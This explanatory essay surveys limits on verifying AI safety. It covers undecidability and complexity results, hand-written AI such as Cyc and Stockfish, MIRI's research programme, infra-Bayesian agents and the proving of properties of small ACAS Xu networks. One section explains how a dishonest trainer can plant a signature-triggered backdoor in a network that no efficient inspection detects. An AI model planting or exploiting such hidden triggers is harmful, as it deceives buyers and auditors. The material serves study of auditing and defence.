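Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to machines that stop doesn't solve the verification problem. He accepts that a computer can check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, but a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can certify safety properties in general across all possible finite systems. A developer who runs a known program on a known machine doesn't need such an algorithm. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI able to rewrite itself could become any of the possible finite systems.

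He then proves a theorem about systems that rewrite themselves. If a fixed rule for how systems change themselves makes at least one safe system unsafe, then, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every system whether the next change will preserve its safety status. The proof treats preserving that status as another property of behaviour and applies Rice's theorem to it.

He concludes from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. That doesn't follow, because he again applies a result about all systems taken together to each individual system. For example, a chatbot could pick every reply from an approved list but change its way of choosing every day. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet it would be easy to prove that it will always give an approved reply.

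The same idea works for systems that can update themselves. If the first version is safe, and the system can install a new version only with a checked proof that the new one is safe and keeps this rule, then every later version is also safe. Gumbau Mezquita considers such restrictions a sacrifice of generality. He has a point, since the system would have to reject every improvement it couldn't prove safe, and nobody knows how many that would be.

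He also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor weaker than the AI would miss things, and one strong enough would need a supervisor of its own. But a checker can be less capable than whoever produced what it checks. Isabelle/HOL checked the seL4 proof, though it could not have designed the kernel. The limited checkers in Gumbau Mezquita's theorem are given only a system's outputs on a finite number of inputs, so the theorem is about testing. A proof can also use the code or the weights, as the proof about the small ReLU network did.

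### Undecidable problems and slow ones

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case of it, and intractable if the algorithms that can do so take too long to be useful. A language model with a maximum length for its prompts and replies has finitely many inputs, so questions about its outputs are decidable, but answering them would take too long. Even for simple networks, proving that a specification holds is NP-complete, which means nobody knows how to do it quickly in every case.

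Claims that a problem is intractable usually rest on a conjecture, and some conjectures support stronger claims than others. Gumbau Mezquita writes that some checks on a fixed system have no sub-exponential method, assuming that P ≠ PSPACE. Under this conjecture, some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time stays below a fixed power of the input's size. They could still have algorithms with running times between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√n, so his claim needs a stronger assumption.

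For many problems the stronger assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which n variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow sets out the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. The new algorithm's running time is about

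2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) eventually shrinks towards zero, so the exponent falls below cn for every c, however small.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, though. With natural logarithms, going from a million variables to 10^100 only halves it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that 3-SAT solvers already use. The algorithm also gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. P versus NP remains open.

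The refutation removed the support for many hardness results that assumed the hypothesis, including several about finding groups of mutually connected points in a graph. Fortnow notes that those results may still be true. Anyone who relies on the hypothesis to claim that some safety check must take exponential time now needs another argument, but the refutation has not made any network easier to verify.

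Two other standard conjectures were disproved in the same month. One was that no algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero substantially faster than the known method, which takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Anthropic's new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps, which would be around 1% fewer for a million numbers, all else being equal. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a draft from two years earlier that listed his reasons for believing all three conjectures, mainly that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. He now suggests weaker replacements, such as the conjecture that 3-SAT needs more than 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1.

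AI systems that are better than people at finding algorithms could weaken this kind of evidence. Turing's and Rice's theorems would still hold, because their proofs don't depend on how fast any algorithm can be.

### Flaws that someone plants on purpose

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a flaw in a network so that no efficient inspection will find it. Of these results, this is the most serious for anyone who hopes to inspect finished networks.

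One version uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. For example, a bank might buy a network to decide on loans. The seller adds a hidden check that makes the network approve any application whose small details form a valid signature. The seller can then get any application approved by adjusting a few digits. An auditor who only runs the network would have to forge a signature to trigger the flaw, which is infeasible however many tests they run.

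An auditor who could read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and her colleagues therefore gave a second construction for some simple kinds of network, in which some of the weights are random numbers that training never changes. The trainer draws these numbers from a slightly skewed distribution with a secret pattern. Telling these numbers apart from ordinary random ones is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable, so even an auditor who has every weight can't tell the tampered network from a clean one in any reasonable time.

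This result rules out an efficient method that examines only the weights and always distinguishes clean networks from tampered ones. An auditor with unlimited time would succeed, so the problem is intractability. The result also depends on conjectures, and people have had some reason to be less sure of conjectures like these since October 2026. The 3-SAT algorithm itself doesn't threaten them, because it is slower in practice than solvers that already fail to forge signatures.

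The result concerns a trainer who deliberately deceives, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training would hide a flaw so well by accident. A buyer can also ask for more than the weights, such as proof that the random numbers came from a public source the seller couldn't influence. An honest seller could provide that proof, and the requirement would prevent a dishonest seller from inserting the secret pattern.

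## Cyc and Stockfish as tests of hand-written AI

Until the early 2010s, many leading AI systems consisted of hand-written rules and facts that anyone with the code could read. Two such systems lasted long enough to be compared with learned ones: Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge, and the chess program Stockfish. Neural networks overtook both approaches, but only Stockfish's developers measured by how much.

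### Forty years of writing down common sense

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984. He thought a machine could not learn much by reading until it knew the things writers leave out because every reader knows them. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. His team planned to enter about a million such facts by hand, so that from the mid-1990s Cyc could start to pick up the rest from text.

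The Cyc team often started from ordinary sentences. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know the head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. A Cyc employee would identify these two facts, extend the first to all animals, and write that broader fact in a logical language called CycL.

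Cyc answers questions by chaining such facts together. One of Lenat and Marcus's examples is whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Six rules are enough:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
4. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
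6. People smile when something makes them happy.

In logical form, rule 2 is "for all x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y". The program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Rules 1 and 2 imply that the person loves the daughter. Rules 3 and 4 imply that the person knows the daughter has accomplished something significant. Rule 5 then implies that the person is happy, and rule 6 that the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption. The answer is therefore yes, and these steps explain why.

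If Cyc gives a wrong answer, someone can find the faulty rule and change it, which is very hard to do with a neural network. But a readable argument can still be unreliable. Cyc's rules have exceptions (some parents don't love their children), so they hold only by default and produce strong arguments rather than proofs. These arguments are often a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would hold only 37% of the time. Cyc mostly avoids probabilities and instead weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion.

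Speed was another problem. CycL can express almost anything people say, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, but there is no known way to reason quickly in such an expressive logic. Lenat's company, Cycorp, worked around this with more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, including one for balancing chemical equations. The general-purpose reasoner ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off.

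Cyc's first million assertions took about 100 person-years. By 2023 it had tens of millions and had taken 2,000 person-years of work, about 90 times as much as designing, writing and verifying seL4. Liu's *Cyc*, a history of the project, puts the cost at $200 million.

Cyc did find customers. About half of Cycorp's revenue came from US government agencies, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, and much of its work let people search several databases with a single query. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies and show the reasoning behind each choice.

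Cyc never did much of the learning that Lenat expected, and in 2023 people still checked every new assertion by hand. Cycorp published so little that it is hard to compare Cyc with learned systems. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who favour symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that there was no published systematic evaluation of Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy is one reason Cyc had little influence on other researchers.

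One of Lenat's own examples provides a rough test. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat argued in 1995 that statistics about words could not settle such questions. By 2019, language models answered more than 90% of such questions correctly after training on large amounts of text and then on similar puzzles.

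### How a network took over Stockfish's judgement

Chess allows a much cleaner comparison because two versions of a program can play thousands of games against each other. Stockfish is a free chess program developed by volunteers. Its evaluation function scores each position, and its search uses the scores to choose a move.

The search method, alpha-beta, is ordinary code. Suppose Stockfish has found that move A leads to a score of at least +0.5 whatever the opponent does. It then looks at move B and finds a reply that brings the score down to −1. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −1, and Stockfish drops it without checking the other replies.

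Stockfish's evaluation was also hand-written until 2020. Experts wrote formulas for chess concepts such as king safety, and the developers tuned them with test games. Anyone could read how much each concept added to the score, though the exact numbers depended a lot on trial and error.

In August 2020 the developers added a small network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") that could do the same job. They gave it only basic information about the position and trained it on scores from moderately deep searches of millions of positions. Most moves change only a few of the inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again.

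Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the network against the hand-written evaluation. In the first, the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, which gave it 63% of the points. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a share s of the points corresponds to an Elo difference of

400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)),

or about 93 here. In the second test, with more time per move, the difference was 89. The network roughly halves the number of positions that Stockfish can examine per second, according to the project's wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. It won because it judged positions better, even though the search covered fewer of them.

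Stockfish 12, released the following month, used the network by default. The hand-written evaluation was kept for positions in which one side was so far ahead that a quick, rough score was good enough. The developers had hoped it would also lead to improvements in the network or the search, but it never did. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reports that by July 2023 it made up about a quarter of the code and added only about 2 Elo points, so the developers deleted it. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to 24 February 2024. By then the network's lead over the hand-written evaluation had grown to about 250 Elo points, enough to score 81% in a match.

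A gap that size decides matches between programs, but it would matter much less to someone who only wanted to beat people. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with a hand-written evaluation. So a readable evaluation was good enough for superhuman chess, and developers dropped it because they were competing with other programs.

The search code is still readable. It considers only legal moves, so Stockfish can't play an illegal one however badly the network misjudges a position. A programmer can also trace the line of play behind a move, down to the last position and its score, but the trace doesn't explain the score, which comes from the network's weights. No one could read a whole search either, since Stockfish 18 can examine more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

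Some human chess knowledge has since come back as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added inputs that describe threats, and Stockfish 19, from 2026, added some that describe pairs of pawns. People still choose some of the network's inputs, but training on hundreds of billions of positions determines how much each one counts.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general lesson from cases like chess. He argued that since the 1950s researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into AI systems, and that these systems have then lost to ones that use large amounts of computing for search and learning. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that he still held this view in 2025, when he said that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably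 a mistake".

The same article cites Stockfish, which combines a network with a symbolic tree of moves, as evidence that Sutton overstates his case. But search is one of the two methods he recommends, and the network replaced the hand-written chess knowledge, as one would expect from his essay. So the lesson counts against hand-written knowledge but not against readable code in general.

The lesson is also a pattern in past results, not a theorem, and it is about performance. People who use seL4 want a proof, so a faster learned kernel without one would be no use to them. The lesson may also depend on who writes the system. Cyc took 2,000 person-years because people wrote it, whereas AI systems can now write code very quickly. Some researchers also hope to extract readable programs from trained networks.

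### Where readable models do as well

For some tasks, a readable model may perform as well as an opaque one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Her main reason was that readable models usually do just as well on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income.

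One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules, and on data from Florida it produced this one:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
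- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list is about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid similarly found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

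COMPAS is opaque largely because its owner keeps the formula secret, so the example doesn't show that a large network would have no advantage. Rudin also makes that wider claim for data in tables with meaningful columns. She reasons that many different models often fit such data about equally well, and a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one.

This reasoning may not extend to language. "Age" means the same thing in every row of a table, but the fifth word of a text could be anything, and its meaning depends on the words around it. A rule is readable only if it refers to things people can understand, and a language model has to learn those things in training. Larger language models have also kept predicting text better than smaller ones, which suggests that no short list of rules could predict text nearly as well as the best models. Researchers who want readable language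 models therefore mostly keep the network and try to make its parts easier to understand.

### Mixed systems

"Neurosymbolic" systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or logic. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a system that answers questions about pictures, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program works out the answer. Mao told Scientific American that a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth of that.

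For control, it matters whether the neural network or the symbolic program comes last. If Mao's network mistakes a cube for a ball, the program will reason correctly about the wrong object. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, the network suggests additions to the diagram and a symbolic program derives the proof, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

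Lenat and Marcus hoped to combine Cyc with language models, which could translate English into CycL. They asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. Later models are much better at formal languages, as their success with the seL4 theorems shows. Mistakes do little harm there, because Isabelle rejects any step that doesn't follow.

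### Networks made of curves

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are an attempt to make the network itself easier to read. They take their name from a theorem that any continuous function of several numbers can be built from addition and functions of a single number. Multiplication, for example, needs only addition, subtraction and squaring, apart from the division by 4:

x · y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

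In a KAN, training gives each connection a curve instead of a single weight. People can plot the curve and perhaps recognise it as a familiar function, such as x². *An Alternative to Conventional Neural Networks* (Scientific American, 2024) reports that Ziming Liu of MIT and his colleagues tried KANs on a problem about mathematical knots. A KAN with 200 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did better than an ordinary network with about 300,000.

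A network that small is much easier to read because a person can look through all its curves. Liu's team also hoped to use KANs in language models, but a KAN took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. A language model made of billions of curves would also be hard to read.

### Are networks enough?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought AI would need a large symbolic component. One reason for doubt, given by Sublime (2024) in *The AI Race*, is that networks adapt badly to new situations. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, could beat top players but could not cope with maps it hadn't trained on.

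Since the survey, AI systems built on networks have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found a faster algorithm for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. These results make it much harder to argue that networks can't reason, though they don't settle the question about human intelligence in general. As the respondents could point out, today's systems aren't networks alone, since they also write and run ordinary code. But the symbolic parts are mostly general tools, such as programming languages and proof checkers, and nobody had to write down the knowledge by hand first, as Lenat's team did.

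## MIRI's search for a more understandable basis for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, looked for an alternative to both hand-written systems like Cyc and trained networks. It wanted an AI as general as a trained network but built on principles that people understand. It first worked on theory about idealised reasoners. From 2017 it also tried to build software on a new basis, mostly in private, but its leaders gave up on that project in 2020.

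MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. A textbook agent is separate from the problem it solves, as a chess player is separate from the board. Soares (2018) writes in *2018 Update* that MIRI wanted to know how a reasoner should think when it is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and must reason about itself.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

One result of this work is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which addresses how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove or disprove. An AI predicting what a program will do often faces this problem, because the answer follows from the code but may take too long to work out.

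Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of doubt. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so in the logician's sense "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would give a 7 a probability of 10%.

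Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices, and the traders are computer programs that read those prices and place orders. Each day, a slow theorem prover publishes more proved statements. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n stays below a fixed power of n.

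A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $5 by then, and its ten shares are worth $10. After that it gains 50 cents every day at no risk, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents forever.

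Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two statements is true but can never prove either one. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1. A logical inductor has to learn to avoid such mismatched prices too.

### What the theorem guarantees

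The main theorem is that for every such theorem prover, some algorithm meets the criterion. Many other properties follow, because a trader could make money from any pattern that an efficient program can detect but the prices don't reflect.

For example, the price of every statement must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat this forever, never risking more than the price of one share. In the long run, the prices also satisfy the laws of probability. If the digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. If a program's outputs always stay within a certain range, the inductor learns this too, often long before it could run the program on the inputs in question. Someone checking a specification would want something close to this last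 property.

The algorithm works in four steps:

1. List every efficient trader, by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit.
2. Give each trader a budget, and shrink its orders so that it can't lose more than that.
3. Combine the traders into one firm, with smaller stakes for traders further down the list. On day n, only the first n take part.
4. Find prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's trades, whatever turns out to be true.

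The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1, so the firm can't gain more than a dollar in total. If any single trader exploited the market, the firm would too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

Step 4 requires suitable prices to exist, which some statements make difficult. One example is "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise, it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

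### Why nobody can use it

The algorithm finds its prices by trying every possible list of prices until one works. To enforce the budgets, it checks every combination of true and false for the statements that the traders have bet on, and 100 independent statements have about 10^30 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Allowing only faster traders would speed up the algorithm, but its prices would then reflect fewer patterns.

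Even with faster computers, no program could calculate, for every provable statement and every level below $1, a day after which a logical inductor's price for the statement would always stay above that level. If a program could do this, people could use it to find out whether any given statement is provable. They would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the price failed to stay above after the calculated day. One search would always succeed, because in the long run a logical inductor keeps the price of an unprovable statement some distance below $1. But no program can decide provability in general, for much the same reason that no program can decide whether any given program will stop.

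So the guarantees cover only what happens eventually, and there is no general way to calculate when. One could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense and the result would still be a logical inductor. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to certify what a system will do next week. The algorithm also makes no decisions, and its inner workings are hard to understand. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

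Soares values MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts as "deconfusion", by which he means becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. He writes that a few years earlier, nobody could write down any such theory. That is a fair description of the achievement, but MIRI did not intend the theory as a design for an AI, and how far it is from a working, controllable AI is unknown.

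### The research that MIRI kept private

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI had begun a second line of research in 2017, based on his ideas and those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. He named three themes. The most ambitious was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start to be transparent, as an alternative to gradient descent. Another was to make parts of thinking very transparent without going back to the hand-written symbolic AI of earlier decades. The third was to run experiments on specific problems in making AI pursue the goals people intend.

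MIRI wanted the new methods to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, though they did not have to match machine learning in speed or efficiency. Soares warned that they would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and analysed it with type theory, a branch of logic that classifies what each piece of a program can take in and produce. MIRI wanted to hire more engineers because it thought that building software to test ideas would let more people contribute than pure theory had.

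MIRI disclosed little else. Under a new policy, it kept results internal unless someone decided to release them. Soares worried that a good theory of optimisation might help people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. He thought MIRI could safely publish something like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and makes computing safer but no faster. But he noted that probability theory helped people invent machine learning, and that it is hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery a new idea will turn out to be. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

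He expected the secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get outside criticism. Still, he was optimistic, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

The project ended about two years later. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because they thought the work was moving too slowly to be ready before other people built artificial general intelligence. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

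### How much the failure proves

Soares didn't know whether the work got stuck because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. People outside MIRI are in a worse position to judge because they haven't seen the designs or an account of where the work got stuck.

MIRI's failure would be bad news for all other attempts if the problem is simply too hard, but it would have little bearing on them if the cause was a flawed theory or poor execution. The failure is weak evidence that the problem is too hard. The effort lasted about four years and was small next to Cyc. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020 on all its activities, including moving staff out of the city during the pandemic. MIRI also did not prove that no such foundation exists, and Soares was among those who still had some hope for the theory.

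The failure does show that a team that believed in the idea and had money to pursue it could not make enough progress in four years to convince itself to continue. It also shows that a research group's private optimism is a poor forecast. Because the team published so little, the next group to try would learn almost nothing about which approaches to avoid.

MIRI had explicitly set aside the goal of competing with machine learning on efficiency, which is risky if the Bitter Lesson holds. Even if MIRI had succeeded on its own terms, a transparent method that needed vastly more computing than gradient descent might never have replaced it.

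### From research to policy

After 2020, MIRI's leaders looked for another technical plan but found none they trusted. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the organisation turned mainly to policy and public outreach because it thought technical research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book that governments should agree to halt the development of superhuman AI, because AI is advancing much faster than research on understanding it.

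### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and former research associate at MIRI, continued to work on theory and published her results. Her "learning-theoretic agenda" uses the mathematics of learning to study what an AI will do as it learns about its surroundings. The eventual aim is an AI that would reliably learn what its user values and act on it. She is now at the Technion in Israel and at CORAL, a small research organisation.

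In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described the problem that she and Alexander Appel set out to solve. Most guarantees about learning assume that the learner starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is exactly true. The real world is too complicated for any such list, especially when the world includes other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy comes from a certain list. Alice's best response to the strategies on the list may not be on the list itself, which would make Bob's assumption false.

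Kosoy and Appel's answer, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis leave some things unspecified by using a set of probability distributions. The agent picks the action with the best worst case across that set.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, for reasons the agent doesn't know. The agent plays the second machine because it pays an average of at least 40 cents a round, while the first might average only 30 cents.

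An ordinary Bayesian agent must first decide how likely each possibility is. If it treats them all as equally likely, it also picks the second machine. If its designer was confident the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4, it picks the first and may earn only 30 cents a round.

The cautious agent can lose out too. If the machines pay 70 and 40 cents, it keeps playing the worse one, and no run of good results from the other will make it switch, since somebody might be producing those results to mislead it. Its guarantee also depends on the ranges being right. If the second machine's probability fell to 0.2, the agent would get 20 cents. Infra-Bayesianism still needs a true description of the world, though a less exact one than ordinary Bayesian learning needs.

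Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on machines with a hidden trap. In risky worlds, the machine that seemed better occasionally cost the player 1,000 points. When 99% of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe hit the trap in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct starting odds did as well as the infra-Bayesian one, so the advantage came from not needing those odds. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's typical loss compared with perfect play was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The program handles only simple choices with a few possible outcomes, and can't yet handle plans with several steps.

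### From a guarantee to a fast algorithm

In a harder version of the problem, the agent has many hypotheses, each with its own set of possibilities, and must learn which one is true. Researchers measure its success by its regret:

regret after T rounds = T × (best worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis) − (total reward earned)

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved that for a large class of problems, an agent can keep its regret after T rounds to about √T. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round, and the regret per round keeps shrinking. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, extended such guarantees to some problems in which actions have lasting effects. Neither paper gave an algorithm fast enough to run on large problems.

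In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026), Kosoy and Pathak found one for the special case where each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the agent's action to the average outcome. The agent starts by assuming that its opponent, who picks the outcomes, can do hardly anything. It chooses the action with the best worst case under that assumption and repeats it. If the average outcome falls outside what it thought possible, the agent assumes the opponent can do more and chooses again. Each revision expands the assumption so much that there can be only a few revisions, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T.

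The special case is narrow because it requires the possible actions and the possible outcomes each to form a ball, the higher-dimensional version of a disc. If the outcomes instead form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the problem becomes NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find the best action, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak call their result "a small step" towards the learning algorithms they think safe AI needs. It came six years after Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, and it applies to problems far simpler than anything a language model does.

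AI may speed up this work. According to an update in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's overview of the programme, there are more problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them. Kosoy and Pathak, working mostly by themselves, reached a regret of about T^(2/3), or 10,000 after a million rounds. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved it to about √T. The key change was to let the agent abandon an action as soon as the results looked wrong, instead of always waiting for a fixed number of rounds. Slow progress on theory was one reason MIRI's leaders gave up, and AI help of this kind could make it faster, but the same systems also speed up the development of the AI that the theory is meant to control.

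## Aircraft collision avoidance and networks small enough to prove

Kosoy works on guarantees for AI systems that nobody has built yet, while other researchers try to prove properties of networks that have already been trained. They often test their methods on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

### From a table to 45 networks

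ACAS Xu began as a table of scores that its designers had calculated in advance, rating each possible turn in a very large number of situations. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, too much for the computers on many aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that small networks trained to reproduce the scores did as well as the table in simulated encounters.

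*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that became the test case. Its 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The choice of network depends on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are at about the same height, which the designers rounded to one of nine values.

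The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested the original system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network also produces outputs for all the situations in between, and any of those could be wrong. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties to prove. The third, for example, applies when:

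- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3 degrees of straight ahead,
- it is flying almost directly towards the aircraft at 960 feet per second or more, and
- the aircraft itself is flying at 980 feet per second or more.

In all such situations, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Other properties require a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, and no turn when the intruder is far away.

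### Interval bounds and case splitting

To prove a property like this, a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) has to deal with infinitely many inputs at once. The simplest method is to pass a whole range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Take this small network, with x anywhere from 0 to 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 0.6. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, and so does h₂. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 1, which is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 0.5 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = 0, but interval bounds are calculated without taking into account that both depend on the same x.

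The verifier can get a better bound by splitting the problem at x = 0.5:

- If x is 0.5 or more, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is x − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5.
- If x is 0.5 or less, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.5 − x, so y is again at most 0.5.

The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 0.5 and the specification holds. No smaller upper bound is possible, because y equals 0.5 at both ends of the range.

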